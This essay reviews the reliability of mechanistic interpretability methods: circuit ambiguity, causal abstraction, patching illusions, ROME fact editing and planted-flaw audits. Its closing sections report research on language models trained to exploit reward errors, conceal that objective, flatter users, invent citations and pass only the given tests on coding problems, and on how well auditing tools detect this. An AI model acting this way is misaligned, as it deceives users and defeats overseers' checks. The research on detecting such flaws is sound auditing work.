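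Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one interpreted circuit. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. By the same method, the example with A and B has three circuits, because A and B together count as a third, and many of the 85 presumably overlap in a similar way. Training a network on several tasks at once also reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks, and language models learn many tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks may not be representative, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should have to demonstrate it. That seems fair, since nobody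 can list all the circuits in a language model, and researchers usually publish whichever one they found.

They also ask whether this matters. Physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, several explanations of a model may work equally well if the goal is only to predict or control it. The choice between them matters more to someone who wants to know which algorithm the model really runs, as many mechanistic researchers do.

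### Fitting an algorithm to a network that can't do the task

Researchers can start from an algorithm and search for it in a network. The formal theory behind this approach is called causal abstraction, and its standard test is the interchange intervention. Suppose the algorithm for the name task has one internal variable that records whether the names come in the order A, B, B or A, B, A. The researcher runs the algorithm on one sentence but sets the variable to its value for a second sentence with the other order, so the algorithm outputs the other name. Then the researcher runs the network on the first sentence, but replaces the part of the activations thought to hold the variable with the same part from the second sentence. The algorithm matches the network well if the network's answer changes in the same way as the algorithm's in a high share of cases.

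The variable may not be in particular neurons, so the researcher translates the activations h into new coordinates with a reversible map φ, replaces some of the coordinates, and translates back with φ⁻¹. The theory allows any reversible φ, but most researchers use a linear one, which amounts to rotating the axes.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that this freedom makes the theory uninformative. If φ can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task matches any network that does the task, under fairly mild conditions. The most important condition is that different inputs lead to different activations. A complicated enough φ can then work like a lookup table that identifies the inputs from the activations and sets the altered activations to produce whatever output the algorithm requires.

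The proof shows only that such a map exists, so they also tried to learn one from data, training a small neural network as φ on the name task with the Pythia language models. It matched the algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, on sentences held out from its training. These models can't do the task, so φ must have supplied the solution. Linear maps, by contrast, came close to a perfect match in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model only once the model was fully trained, and they improved roughly in step with the model's own ability.

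So a causal method, if it is flexible enough, also fails the randomized control that Guided Backpropagation failed, even though it intervenes on the network. The linear version did much better, but it assumes that networks store information along straight directions, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways. A researcher who allows for other kinds of storage has no principled way to decide how complicated φ may be. Sutter and colleagues compare this problem to the older debate about probes, where a powerful enough classifier can learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the model, and they note that nobody resolved that debate.

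### Patching that works through an unused route

A linear map can mislead in a different way. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that patching only one direction, or a few, in a layer's activations can make a model behave as if some property of the input had changed, through what they call a dormant parallel pathway.

An invented case with two activations, (u, v), shows how. The activation u is 1 for French texts and −1 for English ones, but nothing later in the model depends on it. The activation v is 0 for every ordinary text, but the model would answer in French if v were ever 1. (In ordinary use, it chooses its language by some other route.) Now patch the diagonal direction, which is an equal mix of u and v, from a French text into an English one:

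- The French text has activations (1, 0), and the English text has (−1, 0).
- Along the direction (1, 1)/√2, their values are 1/√2 and −1/√2, a difference of √2.
- Adding this difference along that direction changes the English activations by (1, 1), from (−1, 0) to (0, 1).

Now v is 1, and the model answers in French. The output depends on v, which normally carries no information about the language. That information is in u, which doesn't affect anything. Someone who patched only the diagonal direction could easily conclude that it represents the language. In this simple case, they could discover the mistake by patching u and v separately. Neither patch would change the output, because v is 0 for both texts and would stay 0.

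Makelov and colleagues don't reject the method, and they discuss what further evidence could show that a patched direction is the one the model uses. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches, but credit the original paper with moving the field forward. Geiger, Potts and others behind the reply helped develop one of the criticized methods, which is a reason to check their argument but not to dismiss it.

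According to Méloux and colleagues, part of the reply is that the method's explanations still let people predict and control the model. They think the dispute goes away once each side says what an explanation is for, and that is mostly right. Someone who only wants the model to answer in French can use v without caring whether the model ever uses it on its own. But someone who wants to know how the model normally chooses its language has learned nothing from the patch, and checking a model for hidden motives also requires knowing how it normally works.

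### Random networks as the null hypothesis

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, since revised) tries to put all these problems in one framework. Its opening demonstration uses a BERT model with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. The researchers looked for correlations between the model's activations and whether a review was positive, and many passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. These correlations are easy to rule out, because about 5 in 100 comparisons pass that threshold by chance, and a standard correction for the number of comparisons removes them. But a probe trained on the same random activations also did better than guessing, and chance doesn't explain that result.

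The paper separates four kinds of failure:

- Estimation error: the result would change with another dataset or random seed, or the researcher made many comparisons without correcting for them.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as with components A and B.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim: for example, a probe can read a concept from the activations, and the researcher reports that the network computes it.

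The proposed remedy turns the randomized control into a statistical test, with random networks as the null hypothesis. The researcher counts how many of B randomized copies score at least as well as the real network:

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 copies matches the real network, p is 1/21, just under 0.05. Most studies could run this many copies, and the copies needn't be completely random. Researchers can randomize one block of layers, rotate the activations or use a half-trained version of the model, and each option tests a different claim.

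On 1,000 film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT were clearly better than guessing at telling positive from negative. No layer was significantly better than 100 BERTs with random weights, though later layers showed an upward trend. A likely reason is that words like "terrible" indicate the sentiment, and a random network still passes them on in scrambled form. For parts of speech, the middle layers did beat the random networks. In a third test, probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. Much of that information was already present in the model's embeddings of the place names, but its last layers did significantly better than random ones. So this model learned some geography, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

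This test addresses the problem that Sutter and colleagues found, because a map that fits random networks perfectly can't fit the trained network any better. It doesn't help with overdetermination, because even if components A and B were both absent from every random network, researchers still wouldn't know whether to report A, B or both. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits instead of picking one, and stating which interventions the explanation is supposed to predict. It exempts exploratory research, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

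### Tests and reviews for circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) had already developed formal tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behavior, whether the behavior is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit has unnecessary parts. They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier research. Circuits deliberately built into a model came close to the ideal, while circuits discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees. Built-in circuits are a useful addition to random networks as controls because they show whether it is possible to pass a test, not just whether it is possible to fail one. Since the built-in circuits did well, the mixed results for discovered circuits can't just mean that the standard was impossible to meet.

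*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on who checks the findings. It describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right but couldn't be compared because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues argue that hospitals or regulators can't rely on findings like these without a way to certify them. They propose an online platform where researchers would post replications, negative results and criticisms of published work at any time, and the community would gradually turn good practice into guidelines for auditors. They also want a record of which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on.

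This is a proposal, not yet a working system, and Lan and colleagues say such guidelines shouldn't be trusted until people have tested them. Their first list of pitfalls covers illusions that break down on other data, cherry-picking, missing random baselines and untested causal claims. All but the last are much the same complaints that people made about XAI, and the list cites the saliency experiments of Adebayo and colleagues.

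### What survives of the difference from XAI

Researchers can answer questions by intervening inside a network that they can't answer with saliency maps. The experiment on names and positions in GPT-2 small ruled out a specific rival explanation, and anyone with the model can repeat it. Researchers can also rule out more explanations with further interventions, which they can't do by looking at a saliency map again. In this respect, mechanistic interpretability does differ from saliency maps, at least in studies that include a random control and test the explanation on inputs other than those it came from.

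The stronger claim that interventions reveal the algorithm a network runs is not justified. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests that the main problem for attribution methods and probes is that many explanations fit the same data, while the main problem for causal methods is that several mechanisms can each produce the same behavior. On this view, the move from XAI to circuits replaced one source of ambiguity with another, though experiments can reduce the new one more easily.

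Positive findings are therefore more reliable than negative ones. If patching a head changes the answer, the head can affect the answer, but if removing it changes nothing, a backup may have taken over. People working on safety often want a negative finding, such as that a model can no longer do something dangerous because engineers have removed the part responsible. But GPT-2 small could still pick the right name after its name movers were removed.

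## Locating a fact in a language model and editing it

If researchers can use an intervention to find where a model stores a mistaken fact, they should be able to correct it there. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to do both in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They traced where GPT models store facts, such as the location of the Space Needle, and then changed individual facts by rewriting the weights there. DARPA's XAI program paid for part of the work, so mechanistic interpretability and explainable AI have shared a funder.

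### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching. Take the sentence "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle":

1. Run the model normally and save its internal state at every token and every layer.
2. Run it again, but add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" at the input. The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
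3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one saved state, at one token and one layer, and let the rest of the computation continue.
4. Do this for every token and layer, and record how much of the probability returns.

The effect of a state is

P(Seattle, noisy run with the state restored) − P(Seattle, noisy run)

Suppose the probability is 0.92 normally and close to 0 with the noise. If restoring one state raises it to 0.40, that state carried enough information to recover over 40% of the lost probability.

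Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring states just before the answer had a large effect, as expected, but so did restoring states in the middle layers at the last token of the subject ("Needle"). Restoring the layer 15 state at that token brought back 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the MLP layers, the blocks of ordinary neurons that alternate with the attention heads.

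They concluded that the middle MLP layers retrieve stored information about a subject as soon as its name is complete, and that attention heads later copy the relevant part to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any fact. The traces are less precise than they look because the method often restores several neighboring layers together. *But is it really in Rome?*, a LessWrong post about the research, points out that the version that restores ten layers together can't identify a single layer that holds the fact.

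### How ROME moves the Eiffel Tower

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) treats one weight matrix W in an MLP layer as a memory. Given a list of numbers k that identifies a subject (the key), the matrix returns another list v that holds information about it (the value), so Wk ≈ v. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome:

1. Find the tower's key, k\*. Run the model on texts that end in "Eiffel Tower" and average the activations that reach W at the last token.
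2. Find a new value, v\*. Use gradient descent to search for an output that makes the model say the tower is in Rome, but that hardly changes how it completes "The Eiffel Tower is a".
3. Change W so that k\* now returns v\*, while disturbing the other memories as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution. In its simplest form, which leaves out a correction for how keys usually vary, the output for any key k changes by

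(k\* · k) / (k\* · k\*) × (v\* − Wk\*)

Suppose the tower's key is (1, 0) and the edit changes its value from (2, 1) to (0, 3), a change of (−2, 2). A subject with the key (0, 1) has no overlap with the tower's key, so its output stays the same. A similar landmark with the key (0.8, 0.6) gets 80% of the change, so its output may also shift toward Rome. A text that never names the tower may not produce a key like the tower's, in which case the edit has very little effect.

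Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their own collection of false statements. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL. An answer counts as right if the model gives it a higher probability than one specific alternative, which is a fairly lenient standard.

| Method | Accepts the new fact | Accepts it when reworded | Leaves similar subjects alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
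| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limits on the change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |

Of the methods Meng and colleagues tested, only ROME did well in all three columns. On their project page, they describe this as the difference between knowing a fact and merely saying it. When asked how to travel from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower, the edited model treats the tower as being in Rome.

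They also tried the edit at different layers and tokens. It worked best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, roughly the location the traces had indicated. They took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

### Checking fact by fact

That comparison used averages over many facts. The averages for tracing and editing can peak in the same layers even if the trace for a particular fact doesn't help choose which layer to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared tracing and editing one fact at a time.

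They used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and 652 CounterFact facts that it knew. For each fact they measured the tracing effect at nine layers, as a share of the probability that the noise had removed. They then edited the fact with ROME at each of those layers and calculated

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit raised this probability as far as it could go.

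If tracing showed where to edit, facts with a strong trace at a layer should have been easier to change there. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was −0.13, slightly the wrong way round. At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in rewrite scores they could explain from each kind of information:

| Information used | Variation explained |
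|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

So once someone knew the layer, knowing the trace explained another 0.1% of the variation.

The 94.7% probably reflects mostly the difference between the last layer and the others, since ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. When nearly every edit succeeds, there is also little variation for tracing to predict. But the result also held for scores based on reworded prompts and similar subjects, and for other editing methods, where the choice of layer explained less.

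Hase and colleagues also changed the task to give tracing a better chance. They tried erasing a fact and strengthening one, tasks where knowing the fact's location seems especially useful. Tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation. It helped most with a task they had built to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject. Even on that task, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than following the traces.

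### What follows about the tracing

The experiment weakens an argument for the tracing. If edits succeed at almost any layer, a successful edit at the traced layer is poor evidence that the fact was stored there. The experiment doesn't show that the tracing is wrong, because restoring a state in the middle layers brings back the answer whatever happens when someone edits the weights elsewhere.

**Tracing is accurate but doesn't show where to edit.** Hase and colleagues read their own results this way, and the evidence supports this reading best. Tracing identifies which states carry a fact while the model is answering, and these may not be where a change in the weights can override that fact. In the terms of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, using a trace to choose which layer to edit is a mismatch between measurement and claim. Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with revealing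 the role of the subject's last token, which is also where ROME works best.

The success of an edit is partly unrelated to where the fact is stored. The traces located many of the 652 facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT normally make their changes, yet the edits worked. Hase and colleagues suggest that a strong change in one layer can override what five or ten other layers contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They left this hypothesis for others to test. It is close to what Meng and colleagues had conjectured about the middle layers, so some of the result shouldn't have been surprising. Where the fact is stored still has some bearing on the edit, since the token matters and edits in late layers generalize badly.

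Later work on a different property, truthfulness, gives more reason to doubt that a successful edit shows where a property is located. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied a method that makes a model more truthful by steering 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen with probes. With the usual way of steering, the chosen heads worked much better than random ones, so the localization seemed to pass a randomized control. Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as training the model without restricting the change to particular heads. They also tried editing 24 random heads one at a time, and for five of them, editing that single head was enough.

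Truthfulness is much broader than the location of a tower, so this result may not carry over to single facts. The chosen heads also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions. But the result still shows that a randomized control can mislead when the intervention is weak, since the random heads may fail only because the edit was poor.

### Edited models in use

An edit could be useful even if nobody understands why it works, but ROME's edits were narrower than the Rome example suggests. According to *But is it really in Rome?*, the edit has no effect when the prompt doesn't name the Eiffel Tower. Another edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The model output "English" when the prompt named her, but "French" when it identified her by one of her films. An edit to "cheese" had no effect on "fromage" but sometimes affected "cheddar". These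 are one person's experiments, and according to the post the results vary with the prompt, but one would expect them from a method that changes the output for one key and others like it.

Meng and colleagues had acknowledged part of this, writing that ROME stores a fact in only one direction, so "the Space Needle is in Seattle" and "the landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) reports a more systematic test, in which prominent editing methods often failed to update related facts consistently.

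Even the edited fact is less reliable than early scores suggested. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, edited models to correct their wrong answers to questions. Six methods averaged 38.5% on one Llama model, compared with about 96% in earlier research. Most of the difference comes from two practices in the earlier tests. Researchers fed the model the correct answer word by word as it wrote, so an early mistake couldn't lead to others. They also cut off its output at the length of the correct answer, which hid any errors that followed. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model gave the right name and then kept repeating it. Other answers continued into irrelevant or false statements. Letting the model finish its answer was enough to lower ROME's score on Llama 3 8B from 78.3% to 55.6%.

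Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits in a row, since anyone who maintains a model would need to correct many facts. The table compares ROME with FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, on their questions:

| Model | ROME, usual test | ROME, realistic test | FT-M, realistic test | ROME after 1,000 edits | FT-M after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 95.5% | 58.5% | 61.1% | 0.1% | 53.1% |
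| Mistral-7b | 84.5% | 55.5% | 56.2% | 0.1% | 45.4% |
| Llama-3-8b | 98.7% | 69.1% | 56.0% | 0.1% | 22.9% |

The last two columns also come from the realistic test. ROME does about as well as fine-tuning on single edits but is useless after a thousand. Fine-tuning isn't a good solution either, because by then the fine-tuned models had lost most of their accuracy on unrelated questions.

The test of 1,000 edits is somewhat unfair to ROME, which Meng and colleagues presented as a tool for understanding models, not for large-scale use. But MEMIT, which they designed for many edits, did almost as badly when the edits were made one at a time. A known bug in ROME was not responsible either. *Rebuilding ROME*, by Gupta and Anumanchipalli, had studied single edits that made the whole model collapse, and Yang and colleagues used a corrected version of ROME.

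*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a simpler kind of failure, in which models edited to make English Darrieux's mother tongue also complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". They do the same if the edit itself used the sentence with "not". All nine methods tested failed on negated prompts, on all four datasets. Liu and colleagues suspect that the edits mostly tie the name to the new word, regardless of the rest of the sentence. Negation is an imperfect test because even unedited language models can struggle with it, but the methods also did much worse when the model only had to judge whether the new fact was true or false. By the project page's own standard, many of these edits change a model's output more than its knowledge.

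### A convincing picture and a practical decision

A causal trace is usually a heatmap with a bright patch over the subject's last token. Like a saliency map, it seems to show where to look, and researchers reasonably assumed it would also show where to edit. They did not test this assumption for individual facts, partly because edits at the highlighted layers worked so well. Early evaluations of editing also used tests that were too easy, as the weaker evaluations in XAI did.

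This failure differs from that of Guided Backpropagation because a causal trace measures a real effect of the model's own states. Causal tracing also led to some useful choices, such as editing at the subject's last token. Only the more specific advice about which layers to edit failed, and Hase and colleagues could test that advice with a correlation because it was precise. Their paper appeared within a year of the original.

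The case also bears on the claim that XAI failed because its explanations weren't causal. Here the explanation was causal, and researchers used it for a task they had chosen themselves, but it was almost no help in deciding which layer to edit. Hase and colleagues still think interpretability is likely to improve editing at some point. They tested short factual statements on two models of at most 6 billion parameters, and the results may differ for larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

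Work from 2026 treats the location of an edit as a matter of convenience. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports edits made in attention instead of MLP layers. Edits are harder to make in attention, and the paper calls the usual choice of MLP layers "a reasonable default rather than a necessary one". *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests edits to a model's moral judgments, applies ROME at a software package's default layer and skips the causal tracing.

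## Finding planted flaws in a model

Auditing a model is harder than editing a fact in it, because the auditor doesn't know what is wrong with the model, or whether anything is. To measure how much their tools help with auditing, researchers in both XAI and mechanistic interpretability have planted flaws in models and asked others to find them.

### Why plant a flaw

The basic experiment has four steps:

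1. Train a model so that it has a particular flaw.
2. Check that the model really has it.
3. Ask people who don't know what the flaw is to find it, some with the tool and some without.
4. Compare how often they succeed.

The experimenters know the right answer because they planted the flaw, whereas researchers interpreting an ordinary network almost never know it. A convincing explanation counts as a success only if it leads someone to the flaw, and people working without the tool provide a baseline. Finding planted flaws is also close to what Amodei promised with his "MRI for AI", so researchers who share that hope can't dismiss the task as irrelevant.

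Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, because the training that plants them tends to tie the trigger very strongly to the wrong response. Experimenters can only plant flaws they have thought of, and they mostly choose ones that can be described in a short phrase. In many of these experiments every model has a flaw, so false alarms carry little penalty.

In practice they could cost a lot. Suppose a tool raises an alarm for 80% of flawed models and 20% of healthy ones. If half of all models are flawed, 80% of the alarms are right. If only 2% are flawed, the share of right alarms is

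(0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.20) = 0.016 / 0.212 ≈ 7.5%

and more than nine alarms in ten are false.

### A flaw the user doesn't suspect

XAI's best-known discovery, the source tag in the horse photographs, was a flaw that nobody had suspected. One success doesn't show how often such flaws go unnoticed. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tried to find out in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the image.

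They planted three signals of this kind: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They used X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs. For example, they pasted a tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who hadn't reached puberty, so a model that was supposed to judge the age of the bones could read the tag instead. To check that a model had learned the shortcut, they took X-rays that it had put in some other age group, added the tag, and calculated

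spurious score = share of these X-rays that the model now labels "pre-puberty"

They called a model flawed if the score was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

First they tested whether saliency maps reveal a signal that the user already knows about. They compared each map with an ideal one that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. These are some of the results for images with a tag:

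| Images and method | Similarity to the ideal map, flawed model | Similarity to the ideal map, normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Hands, plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hands, Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dogs, Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps of the flawed models marked the tag, but the maps of the normal models marked it almost as strongly, even though those models ignored it. For dogs, the plain gradient marked it more strongly in the normal model. An engineer would therefore have learned very little from seeing the tag highlighted. Guided Backpropagation was the best method for confirming a known tag but also among the most prone to false alarms, which fits its tendency to copy whatever is in the picture. None of the methods handled the blurred background reliably.

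If the engineer doesn't know about the tag, she may only have images without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of flawed and normal models on such images and concluded that the maps don't reveal the flaw. The similarity scores support this less clearly than the paper suggests. The maps were fairly similar for Guided Backpropagation (0.64 to 0.75), but for the other methods the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak by the paper's own rule of thumb, so the flaw did change the maps. The conclusion still seems right, because a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, and the engineer has no normal model to compare hers with.

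Then 200 people rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals and others didn't. The control group saw only the model's predictions, and the rest also saw one of three explanations. SmoothGrad is a saliency method. TCAV measures how much the output depends on a concept that the user names. Influence functions rank the training images by how much they affected the answer. The table gives the median ratings:

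| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV clearly rejected the flawed model. Without a warning, the explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant difference, so calling them "ineffective" is slightly harsh. However, a rating of 3 is neutral, and people who saw influence functions were equally neutral about the normal model.

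*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes one measure for every type of explanation, whereas Adebayo and colleagues used a different one for each type. It is also more optimistic, claiming in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. But even if an explanation contains the information needed to detect one, it may not help the engineer much, since she still has to notice that information and understand what it means.

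### Twelve trojans in an image classifier

Saliency maps can reveal a flaw only if an image contains what triggers it. The horse tags were in the contest's photographs, but a dangerous flaw may depend on something that nobody has thought to photograph. Feature synthesis avoids this limitation by making images from scratch, as feature visualization does. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared nine such methods on trojans, which are planted flaws that make a network give a specific wrong answer when the input contains a specific trigger.

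They planted twelve trojans in an ImageNet classifier, four of each type:

| Type | Example of a trigger | Wrong answer | How often it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji pasted into the picture | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Style | Repainting the picture in the style of a jaguar image | Vizsla (a dog) | 98.1% |
| Natural feature | A fork that happens to be in the photograph | Cicada | 30.8% |

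Planting a patch or style trojan required changing only about one training image in 3,000. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points, so someone testing it only on such photographs would have had little reason to suspect twelve hidden flaws.

Before turning to synthesis, the team tested 16 saliency methods on images that already contained a patch, which gave the methods an unfair advantage. They measured how well each map matched the patch's location. Most of the methods struggled to beat an edge detector, a crude baseline that had already exposed weaknesses in some saliency maps in 2018.

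In the main experiment, each synthesis method produced ten images per trojan. A hundred people looked at one method's images and, for each trojan, picked the trigger from eight options. Another hundred saw the images from all nine methods together. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

None of the nine methods reached 50% on average. Three did little or nothing to help: two versions of feature visualization and TABOR, a method designed to recover trojans. The best methods search for a patch that makes the network give the wrong answer on many different images. One of them, SNAFUE, then looks for natural images that the network represents similarly to the patch, so that people can recognize what they are seeing. Showing all nine sets of images together worked best, but not significantly better than the best single methods. No method reliably revealed the style trojans.

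Looking further inside the network made the flaw harder to find, at least with this tool, which bears directly on mechanistic interpretability. The team made pictures of the ten neurons in the second-to-last layer that did most to raise the score of the wrong answer. People did worse with these pictures than with ones made for the output itself. Casper and colleagues think that several neurons probably recognize a trigger together, and that pictures of single neurons contain many distracting details.

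The ranking is tentative. With only twelve trojans, a different selection could change the order, and Casper helped develop several of the winning methods. Some methods draw a small patch, so they could hardly have shown a style that covers the whole picture. Casper and colleagues doubt that failing this benchmark is strong evidence against a tool. But the test was also easier than auditing a real network, where people aren't given eight options that include the right answer. A method that scores just under 50% with those options would be much less helpful if people had to name the trigger themselves.

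### Auditing games with language models

In 2025 Sam Marks and others at Anthropic described a similar experiment with a language model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained the model to exploit errors in how its training rewarded it, and to conceal this objective. Teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three of the four found it, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*.

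This is one of the more encouraging results for auditing, but the number of successful teams doesn't show how much the internal tools contributed. The research also used techniques that need only the model's text, such as making it write the user's next message instead of its own. Four teams and one flaw are too few to estimate how often such an audit would succeed, and the same people can't repeat it because they now know the answer.

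AuditBench makes the test repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. (Marks is one of the researchers behind it, so the benchmark doesn't come from people hostile to internal tools.) It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 kinds of planted behavior, which include always flattering the user, inventing citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety, and subtly favoring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. The researchers planted each behavior in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to admit the behavior, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

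The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each target with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,600.

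| What the agent had | Needs access to activations? | Audits that found the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | No | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus automated continuations of raw text | No | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus automated messages written as the user | No | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus automated answers with a fixed opening | No | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus records of standard test conversations | No | 30.9% |
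| Chat, plus steering the model toward honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The internal tools also included a second kind of steering, SAEs, the logit lens (which shows what the model would output if it stopped at an earlier layer) and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model. Activation oracles and the second kind of steering did better, each beating ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviors. None of the internal tools matched the three best behavioral tools.

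### Reading the averages more closely

The results depend heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. The next table shows how much the five internal tools changed the agent's success on average, compared with chat alone:

| How the researchers planted the behavior | Weaker training against admitting it | Stronger training against admitting it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that describe it | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
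| Conversations that demonstrate it | About 0 | −3.8 points |

Averaged over all four groups, the internal tools made almost no difference, because poor results from honesty steering offset a gain of about three points from the other four tools. Models steered toward honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Every model in the benchmark has a planted flaw, so a false confession wastes only some effort and perhaps one of ten guesses. It would do more harm to someone deciding whether to release a healthy model.

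The best behavioral tool is also less impressive than its overall score of 58.0% suggests. It gives the target model raw text to continue. Models trained on documents tend to produce something like those documents, so the tool exposed the behavior in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits in the two groups of such models. The overall score therefore implies only about 31% on models trained on conversations. On the hardest group, the models with conversations and stronger training, the agent did worse with 9 of the 12 extra tools than with chat alone, and the best tool added 2.1 points. Behavioral tools did not really beat internal ones on that group, because hardly any tool helped.

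The comparison also wasn't quite even. For the three best tools, a second model wrote a variety of prompts, and the agent could give it hints. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques scored no better than chat, mostly because the agent used them badly or not at all. The SAEs, the logit lens and the activation oracles analyzed the same 50 general prompts every time. A behavior that appears only in discussions of particular laws might leave few traces in activations from such prompts. It would be interesting to see how SAEs do when a second model chooses their prompts too.

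Still, SAEs sometimes helped. One model was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 with an SAE, because items about AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. Defenders of SAEs have this kind of discovery in mind. But the agent succeeded in 14 audits with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two behavioral tools. The researchers had also used this model while developing the tools.

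In another case, the SAE produced a good clue but the agent failed to use it. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the given tests. The SAE's items included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool may produce the right evidence without improving the investigation. A human specialist or a more capable agent might have done better with the same clue. The gap also occurs with tools that don't examine a model's internals. Records of test conversations directly described one model's growing enthusiasm, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

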